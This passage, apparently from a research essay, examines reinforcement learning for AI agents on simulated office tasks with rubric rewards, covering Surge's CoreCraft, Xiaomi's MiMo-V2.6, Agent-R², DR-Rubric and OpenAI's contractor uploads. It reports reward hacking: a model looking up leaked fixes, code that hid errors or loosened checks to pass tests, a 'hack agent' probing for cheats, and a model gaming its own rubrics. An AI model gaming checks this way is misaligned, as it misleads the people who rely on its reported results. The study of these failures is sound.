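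Domain experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, and other workers filled in the records. The data is messy on purpose, with some conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the best result on Surge AI's own leaderboard, 42.6%.

### Ten results out of ten

The order search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't show when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the orders for a product in November. It set the limit to ten, got back ten orders, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A human employee would probably have questioned why there were no orders from the first half of the month.

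GPT-5.2 did notice the limit in another task, which Surge AI describes on its website. A customer wanted to know which of four motherboards had sold best in the past two months, and the search for each one returned ten orders. GPT-5.2 concluded that the tools couldn't answer the question and suggested asking the product manager for a report. Claude Opus 4.6 searched again for orders placed before the oldest result. For one motherboard it did this twice and found 21 orders in all. In the first round of searches, the ten latest orders for that motherboard went back only to 9 November, while those for another went back to 20 October, which already suggested that the first was selling faster.

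A model that practises on tasks like these could learn that CoreCraft's order search stops at ten results, which is useless anywhere else, or it could learn the more general lesson that a full page of results probably means there are more, as is true of almost any database. Either lesson would raise the model's score on new CoreCraft tasks, because those use the same search tool, so finding out which one it learned requires a test from outside CoreCraft.

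### The reward and the pass rate

Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open model that Mercor has also trained. Surge randomly selected 1,000 of its tasks for training and held out the other 150. The model attempted each training task 16 times, and Surge updated its weights with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Surge went through the training tasks once, for a total of about 16,000 attempts.

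GPT-5-mini acted as the judge. It read the model's final reply and marked each criterion in the rubric as met or not met. The reward was the share of criteria met:

reward = number of criteria met ÷ number of criteria in the rubric

Surge reports the results on CoreCraft as a pass rate, which is much stricter, because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

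| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 87% | 0.87 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 90% |

A small improvement in the average reward can therefore produce a large jump in the pass rate. The table is only a rough guide, as was the similar arithmetic for DAYJOB.

Partial credit is better for training than rewarding only full passes. On a task with a 5% pass rate, all 16 attempts fail about 44% of the time. If only a full pass earned a reward, the model would learn nothing from those attempts. With partial credit, an attempt that meets seven out of ten criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets six.

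The drawback is that every criterion counts the same. In one CoreCraft task, a customer's computer had a broken cooling system, and an employee asked about her warranty and right of return. Gemini 3 Flash got the warranty right but said the 21-day return period had ended on 26 November, apparently because it took the delivery date from the digits in a shipment number. The computer had arrived on 13 November, so she could still return it on 1 December. If that were the only mistake on a rubric with ten criteria, the reply would still get a reward of 0.9, even though it wrongly refused the customer a refund.

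Another weakness is that the judge relies on the model's final response. For tasks that change the system's records, such as processing a return, checking those records would be safer.

### How big are the gains?

GLM 4.6 improved on the held-out tasks and on every outside test that Mehta and colleagues report:

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.4 |
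| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

On the held-out tasks, the trained model did about as well as GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort (36.86%) and slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%). By the same arithmetic as in the ten-criterion table, the pass rate rises from 25% to 37% when the chance of meeting each criterion goes up by only three or four points, from about 87% to about 90.5%.

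With 150 held-out tasks, luck could account for a good part of the main gain. If each model attempted each task once, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 5.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 22 points.

Mehta and colleagues don't give the number of attempts per task, but it can't have been exactly one. With 150 attempts, 38 passes would give 25.33% and 55 would give 36.67%, and neither matches the published figures. Surge probably ran several attempts per task, which would make the result more precise than this estimate. Comparing both models on the same tasks also improves precision. But Surge reports only one training run, and a second might have turned out noticeably better or worse.

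The number of attempts is known for Toolathlon, where Surge ran the trained model three times on all 108 tasks and it scored 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0%. The similar scores show that the result is repeatable on these tasks, but not that it would hold on others. The gain is about two standard errors if all 324 attempts are treated as independent, but little more than one if each task is counted only once.

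The "before" score is a bigger concern. It is identical to the score Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published for GLM 4.6 in *The Tool Decathlon*, the paper that introduced Toolathlon. The standard deviation and average number of turns also match, so Surge apparently copied the figures instead of running the untrained model again. Some Toolathlon tasks use live information, such as train times, and small differences in set-up can move scores by several points, so part of the 6.8-point gain may not come from the training.

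I would put more weight on all the scores going up than on the size of any one gain. But they all come from the same trained model, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

### How different are the outside tests?

τ²-Bench Retail is close to the training work. The model answers customers, looks things up in a database and applies a shop's policies, so this is nearly the same job at a different shop. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. This is a basic part of nearly all work with tools, and GLM 4.6 was already good at it.

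Toolathlon is the most convincing of the three. It covers 32 applications and 604 tools, and its tasks include managing servers and checking stock. In one task, the model has to find students' Python homework in an inbox, run each file and enter the marks in Canvas, a course management system. A separate script checks the result of each task, so a model can't gain anything there from having learned to write answers that GPT-5-mini rates highly.

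The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon. It solved 19 tasks in each of its three runs, up from 10 before training on CoreCraft. It took an average of 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, which suggests it had learned to keep looking instead of stopping at the first plausible answer.

Training doesn't seem to have improved the model's score on Toolathlon's online-shop tasks. The model scored 30.3% before training, on the 11 e-commerce tasks in Li and colleagues' results, and 30.3% afterwards, on what appear to be the same 11. If it had mostly learned about retail, this score should have risen more than its scores on other tasks. The result therefore fits Surge's view that the model picked up general working habits, although 11 tasks are too few to prove much.

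### What Surge didn't compare

Mehta and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transfer: varied and difficult tasks, rubrics written by experts, and realistic workflows. Their experiment doesn't test any of these reasons. To do that, Surge would have to train more copies of GLM 4.6 under different conditions, such as with rubrics written by a model or in a simpler company with tidy records, and then compare all the copies on the same outside tests. Mehta and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work.

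The experiment is decent evidence that training in CoreCraft helped with other work, but it provides very little evidence about whether the experts were necessary. Surge AI sells training tasks, rubrics and environments "off the shelf", so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion that quality and realism matter.

### ComplexConstraints: expert rubrics without a company

In June 2026, Surge published a second experiment that used expert rubrics as rewards, in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026). This one had no tools or simulated company. The tasks are single requests with many requirements, such as drawing up a schedule or writing a business document. Each task has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19.

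According to the paper, the experts read several models' responses and put the user's intention into their own words before writing any criteria. One user, for example, asks for help improving their Spanish but is already summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

The experts also test each criterion on the judge. They mark a response by hand and check that the judge gives the same mark. Then they edit the response so that the correct mark changes, and check whether the judge's mark changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The author had to rewrite the criterion to explain what counts as alliteration in a poem.

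Surge trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 of these tasks. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching a Qwen model roughly 60 times its size that hadn't been trained on the tasks. These percentages are average rewards, not pass rates, which count only the tasks where a model meets every criterion. A model with an independent 73.4% chance of meeting each of 19 criteria would almost never meet them all.

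The gains carried over to two other tests of following instructions. The model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The largest improvement, 22 points, was in remembering instructions over a long conversation, although the training tasks had no conversations. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* argues that this happened because keeping track of 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as keeping track of requirements that arrive one by one. That seems plausible, but again there was only one training run.

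Surge AI's research page lists AdvancedIF as joint work with Meta, although the paper calls it independently developed. MultiChallenge is therefore the better evidence of transfer.

There is still no direct comparison with rubrics written by a model. The paper cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which human rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. That study measured the quality of the rubrics, not what a model learns from them. The paper also reports that an earlier method using synthetic rubrics gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, compared with 8.4 here. The two experiments started from different models and trained them differently, so the 1.7-point difference could have many causes.

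### From office work to programming

Surge's best evidence for transfer came in August. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, web pages and files. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The test has 731 tasks, so the gain is about 2.6 standard errors. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench, Toolathlon, BFCL and τ²-Bench.

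It also programmed differently, running a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and adding an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes the improvement to habits that both kinds of work need, such as keeping to the original goal and checking that the job is done.

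Practice in the environment may not explain all of the improvement. Before the reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, another open model. It may have learned some of its better behavior from those attempts, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of the two stages. The office tasks were also inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its software, which makes that test less independent than the others.

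The paper is more careful than the CoreCraft paper. It acknowledges that held-out tasks from the same environment share its quirks, and it does not claim statistical significance. It also reports that training on the same 363 tasks a second and third time made the model worse, probably because it was overfitting, or learning those particular tasks too closely. A developer who wants more transfer would apparently have to buy more tasks instead of reusing the old ones.

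According to Surge AI, training on questions about professional PDF documents also improved a Kimi model's results on GDPval. The share of tasks on which it earned at least 90% of the rubric points rose from 19.5% to 32.7%, and it improved even in sectors the training data didn't cover.

### Independent studies find less transfer

Researchers outside Surge have found that transfer is often weak and sometimes negative. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments included a simulated web shop, a search engine and a household. Scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger in the environment where they had trained, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others.

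Less than a tenth of the improvement carried over, whereas in Surge's CoreCraft experiment the gain on Toolathlon was more than half as large as the gain on CoreCraft's own tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because much of a small model's early progress in a simple game comes from learning the rules. GLM 4.6, the model trained in CoreCraft, could already use tools, so it had fewer basics to learn.

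Training on search questions raised the larger model's score in the web shop by 18 points, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the web-shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on this list and struggled without it. Like CoreCraft's search limit, the list shaped what the model learned, but here the habit was no use elsewhere. Training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results.

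Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) saw scores in unseen environments fall as scores in the training environment rose. Their paper, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, examines which training environments limit this decline. The findings are awkward for Surge because realism mattered less than how much information the model had to sort through and how much planning the task required. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a more realistic household did.

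Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, and transfer improved. CoreCraft's messy records may have helped for the same reason. But a program can easily add clutter without an expert who knows what a real support desk looks like. Liu and colleagues tested small models in simple environments, so the finding may not hold for office work with a much stronger model. Still, they changed one feature and measured the effect, which Surge hasn't done.

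Experts don't seem to be essential for transfer either. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba and two Beijing universities, used an automated pipeline to build tasks that span several services, such as booking a restaurant to fit a flight's arrival time. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 2,154 of these tasks and on example solutions to 800 simpler, single-service tasks. After this training, its score rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on an outside test of planning, from 7.0% to 14.0% on one of coordinating services, and from 14.4% to 23.6% on one of general assistant work. These gains are about as large as CoreCraft's in percentage points.

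Automation doesn't guarantee that training will transfer. The untrained model scored 7% on the test of coordinating services, but Yu and colleagues found that the same model scored only 2% after training with EnvACE, a rival method in which a language model simulates the environment. They have an incentive to make a competing method look bad, but a drop like this fits what Xi and Liu found. All the CrossEnv models were small and still failed most of the tasks, so it's unclear whether a model as strong as GLM 4.6 could learn as much from automatically built tasks.

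## Environments built largely by models: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

The CrossEnv models were small, which left open whether a strong model could learn much from tasks that no expert had written. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has since trained a model on such tasks on a much larger scale. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters and comes close to Claude Opus 5 on most of the office-work tests that Xiaomi ran. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how models did nearly all of the work of building thousands of simulated workplaces for training. It doesn't mention any accountant, lawyer or other professional taking part. This is the best evidence so far that developers could largely do without experts.

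Xiaomi is one of several developers that rely on machine-made tasks. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* that the developers of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek all put synthetic data at the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. Those developers say little about how they make the data, whereas Xiaomi describes each step.

### From a seed task to a working office

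Xiaomi starts by surveying common professional tasks and merging them into more general *seed tasks*. Suppose one of these is to check a supplier's invoices against the agreed prices. (The example is invented, but the steps are Xiaomi's.)

A planning agent (a model with instructions and tools) then designs a workplace. It chooses the folders, the software and the contents of each file and database, and searches the web for realistic details. It also plans connections between files. For example, the agreed prices might be in a contract, a later discount in an email and the payments in an accounting database, so finding an overcharge would require checking more than one of them.

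Next, several agents follow the plan to write the files and fill the databases in parallel. A reviewing agent looks for contradictions, such as a supplier whose name changes between files or totals that don't add up, and the pipeline repairs them before moving on to the tasks. Real office files contain many such contradictions, and Surge deliberately left some in CoreCraft, so repairing them may remove something useful for training.

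Most of the software is also an imitation, built by agents to run locally. It updates its records when the model gives a command and returns the same kinds of output and error messages as the original programs. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the workplace, which Xiaomi can reset to the same starting state.

Finally, an agent explores the finished workplace and uses the seed tasks to write new ones that fit what it finds there. Each task comes with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. A program checks facts such as database entries and file formats, and a model checks anything that requires reading. During training, that model was an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6, from before its reinforcement learning.

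People have only a small part in the process Xiaomi describes. Xiaomi collected real files, which people must have written, and put them directly into the workplaces or used them as patterns for new ones. For coding tasks, it also used programming requests from its own employees, bug reports and fixes from public projects, and tasks from licensed data vendors. Xiaomi doesn't say how many tasks the vendors supplied or exactly what "other tasks" it mixed with its machine-made office work, so experts may have had a larger part than the description suggests. It also doesn't name the models that planned, wrote and reviewed the workplaces.

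### What agreement between judges can show

Xiaomi looks for badly worded criteria by having one model judge the same attempt several times and having different models judge it too. For example, if a judge marks "Explains the overcharge clearly" as met only three times out of five, or two models reach different verdicts, the wording is probably ambiguous. Judges will nearly always agree on "States that the supplier overcharged by $4,180" because it leaves much less to interpret.

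The judges will agree just as consistently if the rubric's figure is wrong. Suppose the agent that wrote the rubric missed the discount in the email, and the true overcharge is $5,230. On this criterion, every judge would always fail a model that reads the email and gives the right figure, and pass one that also misses the email. Training on this rubric would teach the model to ignore the email. Xiaomi acknowledges that consistency "alone does not establish that rubrics capture task completion".

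Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each get a criterion wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they go wrong for the same reason.

Models seem to share some weaknesses. For *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, researchers had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model write rubrics for the same 200 tasks. The three sets of rubrics produced broadly similar scores, but a version that people had revised was generally stricter. Comparing only the models' rubrics would not have revealed that all three were too lenient. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that AI graders also fail to judge expert human writing properly, and that training against a grader that prefers machine-written text would produce more of it.

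Xiaomi addresses this by having models of different strengths attempt each task. A reviewing agent then reads the attempts and looks for criteria that reject valid work or accept incomplete work. In the invoice example, one of the stronger models might find the discount, and the reviewer could trace the disagreement to the email and correct the figure. This is better than counting votes because the reviewer can use evidence in the files to overrule the judges.

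It does require at least one model to notice the email, because a consideration that no model raises will stay out of the rubric. Using models from different developers would probably help. In Surge's tax test, Opus warned Anna about her deadline and Astra didn't, so a reviewer with both sets of answers would at least have seen the warning.

### Comparing attempts with each other

Xiaomi grades coding tasks mainly with automated tests. These only pass or fail, so a clean fix earns the same reward as a clumsy one that works. Xiaomi therefore has a model compare the attempts within each group.

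On most coding tasks, a grading agent gets the whole group at once, with the code, the test results and the record of each attempt. It ranks the successful attempts by, for example, whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is as small as it could be, and whether it affects anything outside the task. The software then moves some of the advantage from the worse successes to the better ones. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, and the grader gives two of them full marks for quality and the other two half marks:

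| Attempts | Quality | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean passes | 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 clumsy passes | 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| 12 failures | not ranked | −0.25 | −0.25 |

These advantages are smaller than those in the earlier GRPO table because Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages of the four passes still add up to +3, so the comparison changes which passes the model learns from most without giving passes more weight overall. Failures keep their negative advantage even when their code is elegant.

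Easy tasks have a different problem, which is that all 16 attempts may pass and leave the model with nothing to learn. For some of these, an agent studies earlier attempts in advance and writes one rubric for the solution and another for working habits, such as checking the effects of a change. The reward is then a product:

reward = test result (0 or 1) × solution score × behavior score

A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns a reward of 0.72, and one with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 earns 0.54. The model can now learn from the difference, although both attempts passed every test.

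Xiaomi tested the ranking method by training its smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on code with and without it. Without the ranking, attempts grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate was still rising at step 52. Xiaomi also audited the code from a maintainer's point of view. The model trained without the ranking increasingly wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks to pass the tests, while the model trained with it tended to write smaller patches that did only what the task asked.

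METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, partly for faults like these. Xiaomi gives no counts from its audits, but the result suggests that a model can make some of the judgements a maintainer would. The comparison still has the weakness of any model judge, because a grader that rates the wrong approach higher will now do so within every group.

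### Safeguards against reward hacking

In early experiments, MiMo tended to look up existing fixes instead of working them out. Xiaomi turned these cases into training examples in which the model recognises the faulty reasoning and goes back to the task as given. The company also removed traces of the solutions from the coding environments and cut off network access so that the model couldn't find them online.

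Then a "hack agent" tried to earn the reward without doing the work. It found many weaknesses that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training, and fixing those often revealed more. Xiaomi repeated this until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees described the same slow cycle of testing and repair, but at Xiaomi a model did most of the searching for weaknesses.

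For office tasks, some rubric criteria penalise changes to unrelated files or databases. Xiaomi also writes solutions that only look finished, to test whether the rubric rejects them.

The model can still discover new tricks as it improves, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts throughout the training run. On coding tasks, when the grading agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it resets the reward to zero, which makes the model less likely to repeat the trick. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, or about 500 of the roughly 25,000 in each training step. These attempts do little harm once their reward is zero, but undetected cheating keeps its reward and isn't included in the 2% figure.

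### The price and the results

Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%, or about $330,000. At the $2,000 per task that Foody mentioned for legal environments, the grading budget would have bought about 165 tasks, and Mercor's 1,800 tasks would have cost more than Xiaomi's entire run. However, Xiaomi's figures exclude the earlier training and apparently the cost of building the workplaces.

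The new model did far better than its predecessor:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business software) | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (work across many applications) | 49.1 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| JobBench (tasks that professionals want to delegate) | 25.0 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | 1,107 | 1,673 | 1,708 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 |

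By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer the new model's work on GDPval-AA to the old one's about 96% of the time. The lead over Opus 5 on AutomationBench is less impressive, because it is under three points and at least one of the test's graders rejects correct answers. Opus 5 was also no longer the strongest model by then. In late November, the leaders on GDPval-AA had ratings of about 1,860.

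Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. On DeepSWE, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's predecessor scored 19.0, while Pro scored 58.4 before reinforcement learning and 72.6 after it. Nearly three-quarters of the rise therefore came from earlier stages, which included learning from examples of agents at work. For office work, Xiaomi does not give Pro's scores from before reinforcement learning, only a chart showing that its AutomationBench score improved during the run.

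It does give them for a much smaller model. Xiaomi trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to imitate MiMo, then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks that the company has released publicly, including about 1,000 of the office kind:

| Test | Original Qwen | After imitating MiMo | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
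| OfficeQA Pro (questions about office documents) | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |

Practice in the environments helped on every test, but it accounted for only a tenth to a third of the total gain, and the rest came from copying a stronger model.

### Agent-R²: real files and an "expert" called Claude

*Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pipeline, but with real files instead of invented ones. The team, from Zhejiang University and Baidu, had the model Qwen3.6-Plus read web pages and use task descriptions from O*NET to look for work that someone might do with documents. The model then searched the web for spreadsheets, reports and slides that suited the work, and wrote a task and rubric around them. About 4,000 of 10,000 starting pages led to usable tasks, with an average of 2.5 files and 15 criteria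 each.

Claude Opus 4.5 then solved each task as the "expert", which here means a stronger model. The team used each solution to correct the rubric and as a training example.

The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its score on GDPval, with Gemini 3.1 Pro marking the work against rubrics, rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after it imitated Opus on 3,000 tasks. Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 brought it to 51.0%. Opus itself scored 72.6%. (These aren't win rates against professionals, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's figures.)

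Pan and colleagues also measured how much the real files mattered. They made a second version of 1,000 tasks with files written by a model, and trained a separate copy of the student on each version. The copy trained with real files scored 43.3%, and the other scored 41.4%. Opus needed about two and a half times as many tool calls to work through the real files, which suggests they were messier. But the difference in score is small and comes from a single pair of training runs, so Xiaomi's use of invented files may not have lowered its model's performance much.

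Rubrics made a similarly small difference. Reinforcement learning without them still took the student to 49.5%, only 1.5 points lower than with them. Who wrote the rubrics can therefore hardly have mattered much in this experiment, although better rubrics might have added more.

The team checked 100 tasks by hand and judged 99.8% of the criteria valid, whereas Foody had guessed that half of a model's criteria would be wrong. But 15 of the 100 tasks couldn't be completed with the instructions and files supplied. In one, the files mixed specifications for graphics processors with data on Bitcoin-mining machines.

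A criterion can also look valid because it comes with a quotation. One task asks for a legal memo on behalf of a losing candidate for Virginia's General Assembly. Its rubric cites a source for the ten-day deadline to request a recount and for a bond of $100 per precinct, the sort of details a lawyer would want in the memo. According to another criterion, a contest over an Assembly seat goes to the circuit court where the challenged candidate lives, but Virginia's constitution makes each house the judge of its own members' elections. The error seems to come from confusing a contest with a recount, which does go to court, and any number of judges could apply this criterion and agree on the wrong answer.

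### DR-Rubric: models that research their own rubrics

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing who should write rubrics. In their method, called DR-Rubric, a model researches a question in several rounds of searching before it writes any criteria. They trained copies of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, changing only the source of the rubrics. The last column is the average over all six tests in the study, including two that aren't shown:

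| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 58.6 |
| The questions' original rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The trained model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 61.2 |

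Only some of the original rubrics fit Mei and colleagues' description of them as expert-authored, so the result is not simply a win for models over experts. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which supplied 200 of the 1,000 questions. Another 300 came from ResearchQA, whose criteria come partly from experts' survey articles and partly from a model's own knowledge. For the 400 questions from two further collections, models appear to have written the rubrics from reference answers.

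The differences are also small. The researchers used at most 400 questions per test, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The safest conclusion is that rubrics from GPT-5 or Gemini worked about as well as the mixed originals.

The most interesting results come from the rows of the experiment where the model wrote its own rubrics, because no stronger model was helping. In the first round, its rubric for a question about preventing strokes was dangerous. It rewarded answers that recommended taking warfarin and a newer blood thinner together while switching between them, which conflicts with standard practice. The second round's rubric dropped this advice and gave correct doses instead. Mei and colleagues present this as self-correction. The case is encouraging, but an answer that followed the first rubric would already have earned a reward.

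They then kept going with a larger model, to see when the method would break:

| Round | Average reward during training | Average score on research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 |

By the fourth round, the model was writing fluent answers that had little to do with the question, yet they earned higher rewards than ever under its own rubrics. The fifth round failed. Mei and colleagues found that the share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 rose sharply one round before the collapse, and they recommend stopping at that point. Foody's claim that a model can't reliably mark its own work was right about the fourth round but too strong for the first two or three.

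### Are the models only passing on what they know?

Foody accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks a stronger one writes. On this view, pipelines like Xiaomi's pass existing ability to weaker models more cheaply, but somebody still has to produce that ability first.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Pan and colleagues' student model gained 19 points, about 13 of them from imitation, but remained more than 20 points behind Opus. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that models judge answers about 26% better with human-written rubrics than with their own, a gap that persists in frontier models. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's medical rubrics lacked the fine clinical detail of human-written ones.

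But reinforcement learning can improve a student more than further imitation does. When Pan and colleagues had their student imitate Opus on all 4,000 tasks instead of 3,000, its score rose by only 0.2 points. Using the extra 1,000 for reinforcement learning raised it by 5.7 points. A student can even outperform its teacher. Lyu and colleagues used a large Qwen model to invent tasks, tools and rubrics, then trained a model about a seventeenth of its size on them. The student beat the teacher by 44.7% to 37.7% on customer service for a telecoms company, though it was slightly behind on average. This is possible because the teacher writes the tasks' hidden details, so it can recognise a good solution that it might not have found itself.

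MiMo-V2.6 could be the strongest counterexample. An earlier version of the model judged its office tasks, and its coding rewards depended mainly on tests, so it didn't just learn from a better model's judgments. But if a better model planned the workplaces and wrote the rubrics, MiMo could still have learned from that model. Xiaomi didn't name the models it used for this, so it's unclear whether MiMo improved itself or learned from a rival.

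A decisive experiment would train several copies of the strongest model available, so that no stronger model could write the rubrics. All the copies would train on the same tasks with the same judge. Professionals would write the rubrics for some copies, and the model would write them for others, with no limit on searching or revision. A third group of copies could use rubrics drafted by the model and edited by professionals, since most companies would probably want to work that way. Professionals who had written none of the rubrics would then set new tasks and grade the results without knowing which copy had produced them.

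The criteria that train a model best may not be the ones an expert would write, so checking how closely a model's rubrics resemble an expert's wouldn't be enough. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric-writing model whose criteria matched experts' less precisely after it was trained to tell answers apart. It would be worth keeping both sets of rubrics and using them to score a later, stronger model. Researchers rarely do this, according to *Rubricon* (2026). Rubrics limited to what the earlier model knew should have trouble telling the later model's good answers from its excellent ones.

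The experiment would need about 4,200 independent test attempts per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of three percentage points at a pass rate of around 40%. That is more than three times the number of tasks in GDPval, although comparing the copies on the same tasks would reduce the number needed. Xiaomi's public release makes a smaller version possible. Professionals could rewrite the rubrics for its 1,000 or so office tasks, and anyone with enough computing power could train one copy of the 9-billion-parameter model with the original rubrics and another with the rewritten ones. The results would show whether a small model learns better from human rubrics, but not whether training a frontier model still requires them.

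## Training on recorded work: contractors' files, company archives and product use

Mercor's data rooms, Surge's computer shop and Xiaomi's offices are all *manufactured work*, exercises invented to train or test models. AI developers also want *recorded work*, the data people leave behind while doing their jobs. With recorded work, nobody has to imagine what a client would send or which files an office would contain. But the record rarely includes an assessment of how good the work was, and it often belongs to an employer who never agreed to share it.

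### Files from contractors' past jobs

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the data vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload files from their current and past jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the internal documents that Wired had seen. Each submission paired an original request, such as a manager's instruction, with the work the contractor had produced in response. OpenAI wanted the actual files, including documents, spreadsheets, slides, images and code repositories, rather than summaries. It preferred long or complex work that had taken hours or days.

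Contractors had to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and material such as unreleased product details before uploading anything. OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice on what to delete. OpenAI also accepted invented examples if they were realistic, so some of the collection may not be real work.

News reports differ on what the files were for. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* mentions both training and testing, but the OpenAI document it quotes mentions only testing: "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". The contractor's deliverable would serve as the human baseline, as in GDPval. The same files could also train a model once there was a way to score its attempts.

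OpenAI and Handshake have a separate training project, Stagecraft, which uses made-up work. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers earn at least $50 an hour inventing personas with goals and deliverables and writing tasks for those personas' jobs. The occupations range from soil science to commercial flying. Handshake reviews each submission twice and OpenAI reviews it once more before using it for training.

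Lawyers' main worry about the uploads was that OpenAI relied on each contractor to recognise a secret. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that OpenAI was putting itself "at great risk" if a contractor missed one. The contractors may be at risk too, because a former employer usually owns the file and sharing it could break a non-disclosure agreement, even if the contractor has removed every name.

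Scrubbing can also miss sensitive details, especially in code and structured data. A spreadsheet without the client's name may still contain a link to a folder named after the client, or a sales figure that anyone in the industry would recognise. Thorough scrubbing can make a document hard to understand. OpenAI's list of things to remove included "internal strategy", and a memo on whether to open a new branch may make little sense without it.

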